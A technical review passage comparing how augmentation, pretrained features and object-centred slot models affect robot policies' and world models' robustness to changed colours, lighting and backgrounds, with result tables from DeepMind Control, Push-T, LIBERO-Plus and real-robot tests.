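Keeping hue fixed made little difference to π₀.₅, a larger model, in normal light. Its success rate on the two-ball task was 47.5% without altered images and 51.3% with images altered at fixed hue. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already left it poor at telling the colours apart. They varied the lighting but not the objects' colours, so their results don't show whether a policy trained this way can handle a repainted object.

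Colour can matter even when the instruction doesn't mention it. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) gives the example of a stove light that a policy needs to see. Randomising colours across the whole image can teach the policy to ignore the light, so the paper recolours only selected objects. *ReShoot* (2026) deals with a robot that has to choose between objects. When it repaints the target cube blue in a recorded demonstration, it also changes the instruction to specify the blue cube, which teaches the policy to use colour. The policy trained with the extra repainted recordings succeeded in 10 of 20 trials on the original instruction, against 14 of 20 for one trained without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

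Zero-shot robustness therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which changes are irrelevant. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) lists camera position, lighting and clutter, but not object colour, and requires the policy to succeed when any of the listed factors vary. A bisimulation metric instead uses rewards and transitions to distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones. For a robot that takes instructions, which changes are irrelevant must also depend on the instruction.

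## How far does training on varied colours get?

Once designers have decided which colours a robot should ignore, they can vary those colours during training. *Domain randomisation* changes the scene's appearance or physics in a simulator, while *data augmentation* alters images already collected. Both can remove most of the performance loss from simple colour changes in small simulated tasks. They work less well when photographs replace the backgrounds or several things change at once, and a poorly chosen augmentation can stop a model from learning its task at all.

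### What each method can repaint

A simulator stores each object separately, so it can turn the Push-T block red and leave the canvas white. It can also swap the colours of the block and the anchor, so that a model would have to tell them apart by something other than colour, such as the anchor's fixed position. But *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that a simulator may not exist for a given task.

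An image filter works on any recording, but it applies one rule to the whole frame. On Push-T, that leaves a lot out:

- *Colour jitter* randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The white canvas and grey block have no hue to rotate and no saturation to increase, so they stay somewhere between black and white at any strength.
- *Random convolution* replaces each pixel with a random weighted mix of the colour values in and around it. It can turn the canvas red, but the block then becomes a darker red, because grey is just dimmer white. (This assumes that the filter adds no constant colour of its own.)
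- *Random overlay* blends the frame with an unrelated photograph, usually half and half. Every colour channel of the white canvas stays at least half bright, so the canvas can turn pink but not pure red.

Colour jitter would therefore never produce a red canvas for LeWorldModel to train on, and random convolution would never produce a red block on a white canvas. Whether that matters depends on how far a network generalises from one set of recolourings to another.

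### From random textures to random filters

In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects in simulated scenes with random textures, and it then worked on real images. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), Hansen and Wang point out that this approach assumes the random scenes cover the variation the system will meet later.

Two years later, Lee and colleagues got similar variety without a simulator. They put a random convolution layer in front of the policy and redrew its weights at every training iteration. About a tenth of the time, the layer passed the image through unchanged, because training only on filtered images can be too hard. An extra loss made the policy's internal features more similar for the filtered and unfiltered versions of a frame. At test time, the policy averaged its action probabilities over ten random draws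 of the layer's weights.

One study trained agents on a single level of CoinRun, a platform game, and then changed only the background. Ordinary agents succeeded in 34.6% of the new scenes, agents trained with colour jitter in 43.1%, and agents trained with a layer of random filters and an extra loss in 78.1%. Most of the gain came from the random filters, since agents trained with them but without the extra loss still succeeded in 76.7%.

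Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, relied on such a loss much more heavily. Their agent acts and collects rewards in one colour scheme only. Other colours enter through a penalty:

L = L_RL + λ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖²

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, F gives the features in the network's last hidden layer, and s′ is s with its colours randomised. The penalty is zero when the features don't change with the colours.

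With ordinary domain randomisation, agents did worse as the range of colours grew. In a pole-balancing task, they learned more slowly when the background could take an eighth of all possible colours, and ended up with lower scores when it could take half. In a car-racing game with all colours allowed, they failed to learn. Agents trained with the penalty learned both tasks and scored well across the colours. However, the test colours came from the same range as the colours used for the penalty, so the results show that the penalty makes training more efficient, but not that it helps with colours outside that range.

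### Why strong augmentation destabilises value learning

Many reinforcement learning methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. They train it towards a target:

q = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over next actions a′, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q. The network therefore learns partly from its own estimates.

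In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) identify two ways that strong augmentation disrupts this. One is that altering the next image makes the target random. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and Q̄ values the next state at 50 in its original colours but at 40 through a red filter. The target for the same situation is then 50.5 or 40.6, depending on whether the filter is applied. The network fits these noisy targets, and its errors feed into later targets.

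Altered images are also harder to fit. When the network can't fit them, they dominate its updates and make its estimates worse for ordinary images too.

Adding random convolutions to training can severely reduce performance, even in the training scene. Hansen and colleagues used DrQ, a method that shifts each training image by a few pixels, to train a simulated robot arm to push a cube. The arm succeeded in 76% of episodes in its training scene, but in only 13% when they added random convolutions to the training.

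Imitation learning avoids the noisy targets, because it trains towards a recorded action that stays the same whatever the filter does to the image.

### Two ways to limit the damage

Hansen and Wang's *soft data augmentation*, or SODA, keeps strongly altered images out of reinforcement learning altogether. It works as follows, with E for the encoder that the policy also uses:

1. Train the policy and value function on ordinary images, with only a random crop.
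2. Take stored images o and alter them strongly to get o′.
3. Pass o′ through the encoder and two small extra networks, g and h, to get ẑ = h(g(E(o′))).
4. Pass the ordinary image through slowly updated copies of the encoder and g, to get z* = ḡ(Ē(o)).
5. Scale ẑ and z* to length 1, then adjust E, g and h to reduce ‖ẑ − z*‖².

One round of steps 2 to 5 follows every two reinforcement learning updates. The filters can't make the value targets noisy, because those targets come only from ordinary images. However, the loss compares outputs of the extra networks, while the policy uses the encoder's output directly, so even a loss of zero doesn't guarantee that the policy acts the same way in both colours.

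SVEA, the method of Hansen and colleagues, puts altered images back into value learning but keeps them out of the target:

1. Compute the target q from the ordinary next image.
2. Alter the current image s strongly to get s_aug.
3. Train the value function to give the same answer for both versions, by minimising ½(Q(s, a) − q)² + ½(Q(s_aug, a) − q)².
4. Train the policy on ordinary images only. It shares the value function's encoder, so it benefits from any robustness that the encoder has learned.

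The ordinary next image keeps the target steady, and the ordinary half of the loss limits disruption from images that are hard to fit. With random convolutions, SVEA succeeded in 72% of training episodes on the cube-pushing task. In scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, it succeeded in 48% of episodes, compared with 26% for DrQ without the convolutions.

### Colour scores on the DeepMind Control benchmark

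Hansen and Wang also introduced the *DeepMind Control generalisation benchmark*, which became a common test for these methods. An agent trains in one fixed scene on a simulated task, such as making a two-legged figure walk. It then faces four kinds of new scene. Two randomise the colours of the background, floor and body, either mildly or strongly, and two replace part or all of the background with video. The maximum score is 1,000.

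*Focus On What Matters* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on it. These are the colour results for cartpole swing-up, in which a cart must swing a pole upright and keep it there.

| Method | Training colours | Mild changes | Strong changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (soft actor-critic, no augmentation) | 186 | 178 | 184 |
| DrQ (small random shifts) | 872 | 845 | 717 |
| SODA | 687 | 720 | 585 |
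| SVEA | 809 | 809 | 752 |
| SRM (removes random image frequencies) | 871 | 856 | 752 |
| SGQN (uses maps of influential pixels) | 805 | 764 | 636 |
| SMG (separates foreground from background) | 858 | 854 | 726 |

SAC scored 178 in new colours and DrQ scored 845, but SAC had never learned the task, since it scored only 186 in its training colours. DrQ augments its training images with small shifts, which don't change any colours. The shifts help the agent learn the task, and what it learns happens to survive mild recolouring on this task.

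Later methods have had little room to improve robustness to mild colour changes. Averaged over the five tasks in the comparison, DrQ keeps 88% of its training score under these changes, SVEA 98% and SMG 99%. SMG averages 807 in the mildly changed colours and SVEA 736, but SMG leads by almost as much in the training colours, so its higher score comes mainly from learning the tasks better.

Published results disagree on how much training on varied colours helps with strong colour changes. On cartpole swing-up, Hansen and colleagues reported 586 for DrQ and 837 for SVEA, a gain of 251 points. In Zhang and colleagues' results, shown in the table above, the gain is 35, and DrQ's standard deviation over four runs is 133. Zhang and colleagues reduced the batch size to 64 for every method, which may have affected some methods more than others, and SODA scored unusually low in their experiments even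 in its training colours. Stabilised augmentation probably does help a lot with strong colours, since Hansen and colleagues' averages over all five tasks were 603 for DrQ, 850 for SODA and 895 for SVEA. Progress since SVEA is more mixed. With strong colours, SMG beats SVEA on the standing, walking and running tasks but scores slightly lower on cartpole swing-up and a finger-spinning task.

Video backgrounds leave more room for improvement. When a video replaces the whole background on cartpole swing-up, SVEA scores 510 and SMG 764.

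The type of augmentation also matters more when agents are tested on video backgrounds than on random colours. On random colours, SVEA averages 895 when trained with random convolutions and 889 when trained with photo overlays. On the easier video backgrounds, the averages are 687 and 848. Recolouring a plain scene does little to prepare an agent for a detailed moving background, whereas overlaid photographs add new detail as well as new colours.

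### One change or all of them

Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, varied the parts of the scene separately. They trained agents in the standard scene and tested each one in 100 new versions of it. They compared three kinds of agent on the task of catching a ball in a cup. All three trained with random crops, one also trained with colour jitter, and another also trained with random convolutions.

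| What changes | Crops only | With colour jitter | With random convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 935 | 956 | 949 |
| Body colour | 261 | 928 | 938 |
| Floor | 147 | 949 | 933 |
| Background | 119 | 509 | 582 |
| All of these, plus lighting and camera | 103 | 322 | 411 |

Colour augmentation nearly eliminates the drop in score caused by new body colours and floors, including floors with textures such as grass and ice. New backgrounds, which are landscape photographs, still lower the score by about 40% or more. The floor result doesn't hold for every task. For the walking figure, colour jitter raised the score on new floors from 31 to 535, compared with 925 on the familiar floor.

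Changing everything at once is the hardest test. If each change independently removed its own share of the score, the colour-jitter agent would keep about 48% of its ball-catching score, but it keeps 34%. On the walking task, the predicted and actual values are close, at 7% and 8%, though scores this low leave little room for a difference.

### Augmenting a world model that plans

A world model can fail in more places than a policy, because its predictor depends on the latent state the encoder produces. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung et al., 2026) therefore applies augmentation to both the encoder and the predictor. It builds on TD-MPC2, which plans with predicted latent states but chooses actions by predicted reward and value, without a goal image.

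Half of each training batch gets only small random shifts. The other half also gets a photo overlay. Starting from the first frame, altered or not, the predictor computes the next three latent states. The main loss compares each of these with the encoding of the real later frame, which has only a small shift:

‖ẑₖ − E(oₖ)‖², for k = 1, 2, 3

To do well, the model has to predict the same future from an overlaid frame as from the original. A second loss pulls the overlaid frame's encoding towards the original's.

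Park and colleagues trained each system on clean scenes and tested it on altered ones, with ten random seeds. They used the DeepMind Control tasks and Robosuite, a set of robot-arm tasks.

| System | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
| SRM, the best policy without a world model | 752 | 92 |

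The method helps two quite different designs, the planner and DreamerV3, which uses its world model to train a policy in imagined episodes. The planner goes from the lowest score on both benchmarks to the highest. But the averages also cover background videos and camera movements, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from handling colour changes better. Performance also still drops sharply in the hardest scenes. On two of the robot-arm tasks, VIGOR averages 332 in mildly altered scenes and 146 in the most altered ones.

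Scores were sensitive to the amount of augmentation. On two DeepMind Control tasks, applying the overlay to the whole batch, without the small shifts, gave 48% of VIGOR's score, while the shifts alone gave 83%. Too much augmentation was therefore worse on these tasks than almost none. On two robot-arm tasks the order reversed, with 62% for overlays alone and 47% for shifts alone. The even split did best on both pairs of tasks. Removing the prediction loss hurt most on the robot-arm tasks, where it left 46% of the score.

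The earlier *Dream to Generalize* (2025) also combines mild and strong augmentation in a world model. It drops the usual objective of reconstructing images and trains the model partly by contrasting matching views with non-matching ones. In Park and colleagues' tests, it scored slightly below plain DreamerV3 on both benchmarks. However, it builds on an older version of Dreamer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these changes.

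VIGOR's results are encouraging for LeWorldModel and PLDM, but not conclusive. Those models plan by minimising the distance between a predicted state and a goal image's representation, and a new colour affects both. They also learn from a fixed set of recordings, whereas TD-MPC2 keeps collecting experience as it trains.

### Repainting recorded demonstrations

Large robot policies learn mostly from recordings of real robots. A simulator cannot re-render these recordings in new colours, but generative models can now edit them. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes GenAug, which uses an image generator to change object textures, add distracting objects and replace backgrounds. Newer systems alter whole videos. *GigaBrain-0* (2025) re-renders real robot footage with different textures, colours, lighting and materials to train a vision-language-action model.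 *Worldscape-MoE* (2026) recolours objects and tabletops in a world model's training clips while keeping the recorded actions.

*ReShoot* measures the effect of this kind of repainting. A vision-language model writes a caption for a recorded demonstration, then changes one detail in the caption, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator redraws the footage from both cameras, guided by the new caption and the outlines in the original frames. The outlines keep the robot and objects roughly in place, so the recorded actions still match the footage. Because the generator receives only the caption and outlines, other colours and textures often change too.

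These tests used the OpenVLA-OFT policy, trained for the same number of steps on each dataset. All versions already used ordinary image augmentation, so any gain is beyond what that augmentation provides.

| Training data | LIBERO | Sample of LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 96.9 | 82.3 |
| Half recorded, half repainted | 96.5 | 85.5 |
| Repainted only | 77.0 | 64.3 |

Training on a mixture of real and repainted footage gains 3.2 points on altered scenes and loses almost nothing on ordinary ones. Training on repainted footage alone does much worse on both, so repainted footage can't replace the real recordings.

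Success with new background textures rose by 7 points, but success under new lighting didn't improve, even though the captions often changed the lighting. The largest gain, 22.5 points, was for new camera positions, which the method never alters. Some of the benefit on LIBERO-Plus must therefore come from something other than learning to ignore particular colours. Fei and colleagues' retraining on re-rendered simulator scenes also brought only small gains on lighting and backgrounds.

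Tests on two real robots give more direct evidence about colour. Policies trained on 43 and 100 ordinary recordings never succeeded with recoloured objects. Adding repainted versions of the same recordings raised success to 42.9% and 47.5%, without reducing success on the original objects. This took no extra robot time, but the robots still failed more than half the time with recoloured objects.

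### Choosing what to vary

The gains are usually largest for changes that resemble the training variations, as with random convolutions on colours and videos. In Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game, agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds handled other plain colours far better than agents trained only on black. But visual similarity doesn't reliably predict the gains. Hansen and Wang found that training with photo overlays worked well on random colours, which look nothing like the overlays. On their robot-arm task, random convolutions lowered performance. In scenes with new colours and small changes of camera, lighting and texture, SODA scored 18.0 with overlays and 1.4 with convolutions, compared with 7.2 for plain SAC.

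Training on every colour combination is not practical either. Push-T has only four coloured parts: the canvas, the anchor, the block and the dot. With three brightness levels for each of red, green and blue, each part can take 27 colours, which makes 531,441 combinations. That is almost 29 times the number of samples in the Push-T training set, without counting changes in lighting or texture. A model that learns to ignore each part's colour separately needs far fewer examples, but training does not guarantee that it will learn this way. Even full coverage may not be enough. When Hansen and Wang trained SAC directly on the random colours used in the DeepMind Control test, it either failed to learn the tasks or converged to poor solutions.

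All these methods also assume that the right action, or its value, stays the same after the recolouring. SVEA gives the original and altered images the same target, so if the task is to push the red cube and a filter turns that cube blue, the network learns to treat the blue cube as the red one. Watanabe and colleagues saw similar confusion in their robot with the red and blue balls. Keeping hue fixed, as they did, avoids this problem but doesn't prepare the robot for repainted objects. Rewriting the instruction to match the new colour, as in *ReShoot*, works only when the instruction names the colour. A signal such as a stove light has to be left out of the augmentation.

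## Do pretrained or object-centred features carry over to new colours?

Training on varied images prepares a robot only for changes that someone thought to include. A vision network pretrained on millions of photographs has already processed tables, walls and tools in many colours, so a controller that uses its features may work with a red canvas even if no robot recording contains one. Object-centred models give each object its own latent vector, in the hope that changing one object's colour will leave the other vectors unchanged. Both approaches usually help, but the results depend heavily on the choice of pretrained network, and some pretrained networks do worse in new colours than a network trained from scratch.

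### Frozen ImageNet features

*Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for pretraining. Its method, PIE-G, uses a standard image-recognition network, a ResNet, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It freezes the network's weights and trains a policy and a value function on the features.

On a task where a simulated arm reaches for a toy brick, PIE-G scored 199 in the training colours, and DrQ-v2, the method it builds on, scored 204. When the arm changed colour, PIE-G scored 122 and DrQ-v2 scored 29. When the platform changed colour as well, PIE-G scored 44 and DrQ-v2 scored 0.8. The frozen features helped, but PIE-G still lost more than three quarters of its score when both changed colour.

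Some of that advantage comes from data augmentation, because PIE-G, like SVEA, also trains its policy on strongly altered images. This makes SVEA a fairer comparison than DrQ-v2. On the DeepMind Control benchmark with random colours, PIE-G averages 785 over five tasks and SVEA averages 755. When videos replace the whole background, PIE-G averages 593 over six tasks and SVEA averages 408. ImageNet features added little to augmentation for plain colour changes but much more for detailed backgrounds.

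Performance also depends on which part of the network the features come from. On a walking task in new colours, an agent using features from the second of the ResNet's four stages scored 884, compared with 306 using features from the last. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the last stage is too abstract for control, while the second preserves the outline of the figure. Continuing to train the encoder during control training lowered the score on video backgrounds from 600 to 455, so training on a single scene can undo some of the benefit of pretraining.

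PIE-G also benefits from normalising its features with statistics from the test images. If a new colour raises the average of a feature from 2 to 5, subtracting the new average removes the shift. This is "zero-shot" in a slightly loose sense, because the normalisation adapts to the test images even though the weights stay fixed.

### One vector per object

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* tests whether separating a scene into objects makes a planner more robust. Its model has a fixed number of *slots*, which are latent vectors each meant to represent one object.

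1. A frozen vision network turns the frame into a grid of patch features.
2. Each patch divides its attention among the slots. Its shares add up to one, so the slots compete for it.
3. Each slot becomes a weighted average of the patches it attracted.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, three times for the first frame and twice for each later frame, which starts from the slots of the frame before.

On Push-T, the model has four slots of 128 numbers each, enough for the dot, the block, the anchor and the canvas. The predictor forecasts all four, and the planner's cost is

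C = ¼ Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − gₖ‖²

where ẑₖ is the prediction for slot k and gₖ is the same slot in the goal image. This makes sense only if slot k holds the same object in both, so an extra training loss keeps the slots consistent from one frame to the next.

Repainting the block would ideally disturb only one of the four slots, but it can affect the others because the vision network mixes information between patches before the slots form. For the same reason, a red canvas can change the features of the patches that show the block.

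The paper compares the slot model with DINO-WM, which predicts DINOv2 patch features without grouping them into objects, and LeWorldModel, which learns a single vector from scratch. All three use the same cross-entropy planner. The tests cover Push-T and OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated arm has to bring a cube to within 4 centimetres of a target. Each test changes one factor. On Push-T, the block, the anchor and the canvas turn black, red or blue. The dot is already blue, so it turns black, red or yellow.

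| Change | Slot model | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: colour of an object | Smallest loss | Moderate loss | Collapse |
| Push-T: colour of the canvas | Clear loss | Clear loss | Largest loss |
| Push-T: shape of an object | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Cube: colour of the cube or arm | Little loss | Little loss | Fairly small loss |
| Cube: colour of the floor | Little loss | Little loss | Close to random actions |

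The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them, so the table gives only their order and rough size. The failures with new shapes are expected, because a new shape also changes the physics, and the predictor learned only the old shape's physics.

The cube task is a weaker test than Push-T because only the cube's final position counts, so random actions succeed about 48% of the time. The slot model succeeds about 73% of the time in the original colours. On Push-T, the success rates are 2% for random actions and 84.7% for the slot model.

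Across slot encoders saved at different stages of training, planning success on Push-T had a correlation of 0.96 with a measure of how cleanly the slots separate the objects. Longer training may also have improved the later encoders in other ways. The result supports using well-separated slots for planning in general, but the test used only the original colours, so it gives no direct evidence about new ones.

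### Why DINO-WM looks robust in one study and weak in another

Maes and colleagues reported much worse results for DINO-WM, which scored between 10% and 20% on Push-T after every colour change. The two studies use the same simulator and training recordings but different start and goal states, which explain most of the difference between their results.

| Start and goal states | DINO-WM, original colours | DINO-WM, new colours |
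|---|---|---|
| From expert recordings | 92% to 94% | Moderate loss for objects, more for the canvas |
| From a random policy | 12% to 20% | 10% to 20% |

The top right cell comes from *Better Slots, Better Worlds* and the other three from Maes and colleagues. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* doesn't name the source of its test states, but they were almost certainly expert states, because the slot model's 84.7% is far above any score Maes and colleagues measured on random-policy states. Both rows are consistent with a model that tolerates recoloured objects fairly well, since the scores in the bottom row had little room to fall.

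Differences in the planner can't explain much. Both studies use the same planner settings, except that DINO-WM's colour scores come from Maes and colleagues' February tests, which used the original DINO-WM settings. On expert states, DINO-WM scored 94% with those settings and 92% with the newer ones.

DINO-WM did better in the study with the stronger colours, which is the opposite of what the size of the colour change would predict. Maes and colleagues drew colours at random, so their canvas is typically about 255 units from white, measured as distance across the red, green and blue values. In the other study, pure red and pure blue are 361 units from white and black is 442.

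The severity of a visual change still affects DINO-WM. In the maze task of Toso and colleagues, it lost 10% of its success after a slight background change but 30% after a large colour change. Training its predictor on varied backgrounds cut the average loss from 21.5% to 7.8%, so frozen features and varied training images can evidently work together. Adding a bisimulation layer on top of the frozen features removed the loss.

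Neither study explains why LeWorldModel and PLDM still succeeded in 50.8% of episodes on random-policy states while DINO-WM, which had matched LeWorldModel on expert states, fell to 20% or less. DINO-WM's success on Push-T also varies a lot between papers even without a colour change. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) reports 74.8% in the first of its five compute tiers and 24.3% in the last. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* doesn't specify whether its goal images had the new colours. If they kept the old ones, the test was harder and the models are more robust than their scores suggest.

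Testing DINO-WM from expert states in both old and new colours would settle most of this question, if the test ran a few hundred episodes in each condition and reported the numbers in a table.

### Which pretrained features help?

DINO features have done well so far, but pretraining in general has had less consistent results. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find an object, such as a bed or a fridge, in five simulated houses. They then changed the wall, floor and ceiling materials, the lighting and the sky, and checked that the layout, the goal and the starting positions stayed the same. The success rates below are over 25 training runs per agent.

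| Agent | Training house | New surfaces, lighting and sky |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained from scratch | 93 | 52 |
| PPO with colour jitter | 93 | 52 |
| PPO on frozen MAE features | 92 | 35 |
| PPO on frozen I-JEPA features | 90 | 47 |
| PPO on frozen DINOv2 features | 92 | 72 |
| DreamerV3, trained from scratch | 76 | 61 |
| TD-MPC2, trained from scratch | 99 | 64 |
| TD-MPC2 on frozen DINOv2 features | 99 | 88 |

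DINOv2 features improved both a policy and a planner by at least 20 points. The policy did worse with features from MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, than with no pretraining. I-JEPA, which has the same architecture as MAE but predicts features of the missing parts instead of pixels, did better than MAE, so the pretraining objective matters. The objective can't fully explain DINOv2's lead, because DINOv2 is also larger and was trained on more images.

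DreamerV3 lost only 15 points without pretraining, nearly as few as the best agent. This suggests that robustness may not require pretraining, but the drop was small partly because five of the 25 runs never learned the training house, so their scores had little room to fall.

Changing only the surface materials lowered the score of the best agent, TD-MPC2 with DINOv2, from 99% to 89%, and the average over all eight agents from 94% to 66%. The drop ranged from 9 points in one house to 58 in another. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an agent may use the look of the walls to work out where it is, in which case repainting them also removes a landmark.

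Results for robot arms are similar. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) trained policies on seven kinds of frozen features, then changed the textures in MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Policies using DINOv2 features succeeded in 27% of episodes. Policies using features from an ImageNet ResNet or from R3M, a ResNet trained on videos of people handling objects, never succeeded.

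That seems to conflict with the results of PIE-G, which used an ImageNet ResNet and did well with new textures on a drawer-opening task. PIE-G takes its features from an earlier stage of the network, adapts the normalisation and trains the policy on altered images, and any of these could explain the difference.

### Predicting robustness before training

Predicting a network's robustness before training a policy on it would save a lot of computation. *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, 2026) proposes a measure for doing this with world-action models, which build on large image or video generators.

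They made 1,200 altered versions of 40 clean images from LIBERO, keeping the simulator states the same but changing the lighting, background, noise or camera position.

1. Compute the features of the 40 clean images and find every direction in which those features differ from one another. With 40 images there are 39 such directions.
2. Compute the displacement d, the features of an altered image minus those of its clean partner.
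3. Split d into a part that lies along the 39 directions, Pd, and a part at right angles to them.
4. Calculate the share of the displacement that is at right angles: q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖².

Suppose the features have only two directions and the clean images differ only along the first. If new lighting moves the features by 3 along the first direction and 4 along the second, q is 1 − 9/25, or 0.64. Chun and colleagues call the average of q *nuisance orthogonality*.

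A displacement along the 39 directions is dangerous because the policy uses those directions to tell situations apart. It could mistake new lighting for a bowl in a different place. A displacement at right angles to them doesn't resemble any change among the clean scenes, so the policy can ignore it more easily. Training doesn't guarantee that it will, because the clean recordings contain no examples of such displacements.

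Chun and colleagues compared the scores of nine generators with the success of the policies built on them in LIBERO-Plus.

| Generator | Background: orthogonality | Background: success | Lighting: orthogonality | Lighting: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0.420 | 53.7 | 0.631 | 78.2 |
| FlashMotion | 0.515 | 50.9 | 0.682 | 90.9 |
| FLUX.2, no pretraining | 0.584 | 56.8 | 0.778 | 71.4 |
| MAGI-1 | 0.662 | 66.4 | 0.683 | 87.4 |
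| SANA-Video | 0.696 | 62.3 | 0.803 | 94.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.700 | 69.4 | 0.712 | 82.6 |
| Ovis-U1 | 0.718 | 66.7 | 0.772 | 86.3 |
| Kiwi-Edit | 0.741 | 68.0 | 0.811 | 94.4 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.774 | 84.9 | 0.845 | 98.5 |

The correlation between orthogonality and success is 0.84 for backgrounds and 0.48 for lighting. With nine models, 0.84 is good evidence of a relationship, but 0.48 could easily be chance. FlashMotion, for example, has one of the lowest orthogonality scores for lighting but succeeds in 90.9% of the lighting episodes. Orthogonality therefore looks useful for choosing between generators when backgrounds change, but much less so for lighting.

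None of the scores is high. A random displacement in a 3,000-dimensional feature space would score about 0.99, because 39 directions are a tiny part of the space. Changes in appearance therefore overlap heavily with the directions that distinguish real situations, even in FLUX.2.

The most informative comparison in the table is between FLUX.2 with and without pretraining, because the architecture is the same. Pretraining raises success by 28 points on new backgrounds and 27 under new lighting. Some of that gain may come from learning the tasks better rather than from greater robustness, but Chun and colleagues list no scores for the two versions on ordinary LIBERO that would show how much. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee robustness, since Wan2.2, the extensively pretrained video generator behind Fast-WAM, does slightly worse on new backgrounds than FLUX.2 without pretraining.

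Control training changes the features further. In a separate test with moved cameras, training a policy on FLUX.2 increased the variance between clean scenes by a factor of 13.4, but the displacement from a new camera angle by only about 2.5 to 2.7, so the camera mattered less relative to the scene. With Wan2.2, the variance between scenes grew by a factor of 4.4 and the displacement along the clean directions by 5.6. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that all these results are observational. They didn't change a network's orthogonality to see whether the policy became more robust.

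### A robot arm under purple and cyan light

A controller can also learn from pretrained features without taking them as input. *Robust-WAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from world-action models whose video generators work in a latent space trained to reconstruct pixels. Such a space has to preserve texture and lighting, and Yan and colleagues argue that this makes the actions fragile. Replacing this space with DINO features would discard what the generator learned from huge numbers of videos.

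They keep the generator and add a few extra tokens to the part of the network that produces actions, one per camera for each of eight future frames. During training, an added loss pushes each token's output to match the summary of the real future frame produced by DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. This loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the two, with a weight of 0.1. The robot doesn't need DINOv3 after training.

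Yan and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks: putting a carrot on bread, putting a kiwi in a basket and stacking cups. All demonstrations took place under ordinary white light. The tests used white, purple and cyan light, with 25 trials per task and condition.

| Policy | White light | Purple and cyan light |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 64.0 | 26.7 |
| GE-Act | 80.0 | 57.3 |
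| GE-Act with Robust-WAM | 82.7 | 80.0 |

Under coloured light, the extra training raised GE-Act's success by 22.7 points, which is more than four standard errors with 150 trials each. Its remaining loss of 2.7 points is less certain, because with these numbers of trials the true loss could be anywhere from zero to 13 points.

This is some of the best evidence that pretrained features help a real robot cope with changes in appearance, because the two versions of GE-Act had the same demonstrations and training schedule. But the tests changed only the lighting, and the robot never had to choose between objects by colour, so they can't show whether the method causes the confusion between red and blue balls that Watanabe and colleagues found.

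On LIBERO-Plus, the same method raised Fast-WAM's score from 78.9% to 90.2% under new lighting and from 52.3% to 62.6% on new backgrounds. GE-Act gained 2.4 points on backgrounds and nothing on lighting, where it already scored 95.4%.

DINOv3 isn't essential to the effect. Fast-WAM gained 7.1 points overall when it matched the features of a depth-estimation network instead, compared with 9.2 with DINOv3. Matching the current frame instead of future ones gave only 3.0 points, so much of the benefit comes from predicting what the scene will contain. LDA-1B, which works directly in DINO feature space, scored 90.6% on ordinary LIBERO and 45.5% on LIBERO-Plus. It kept about half its success rate, as did the original Fast-WAM.

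### Pretraining or object structure?

On Push-T, DINO-WM achieves most of the improvement over LeWorldModel without any slots. When an object changes colour, LeWorldModel's performance collapses, DINO-WM's drops moderately and the slot model's drops somewhat less. The slot model's advantage over DINO-WM can't be attributed to object structure alone, because it uses DINOv3 features and DINO-WM uses the older DINOv2. Pretraining may not be the only reason DINO-WM does better than LeWorldModel either, since it represents each frame with about 75,000 numbers and LeWorldModel uses 192.

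Chapin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of object structure, because they trained policies both on frozen DINOv2 patch features and on slots computed from the same frozen network.

| Test | DINOv2 patches | DINOv2 with slots |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new textures | 27 | 48 |
| Simulation, new lighting | 52 | 71 |
| Simulation, extra objects | 39 | 21 |
| Real arm, new textures | 8 | 29 |
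| Real arm, extra objects | 6 | 27 |

Slots raised success by about 20 points under new textures and lighting, beyond any gain from pretraining, but lowered it by 18 points in simulation when extra objects appeared. With only ten slots, the model sometimes merged a new object with the gripper or the target. In a version trained on robot videos, doubling the number of slots raised success with extra objects from 46% to 60%, but lowered it in ordinary scenes from 76% to about 61%.

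The gain for textures and lighting may have causes other than grouping by object. The slot version passes 10 vectors to the policy instead of 196, so the policy has fewer irrelevant details to rely on. Its slot layer also had extra pretraining on everyday photographs. A control that compressed the patches into 10 vectors without grouping them by object would separate these explanations.

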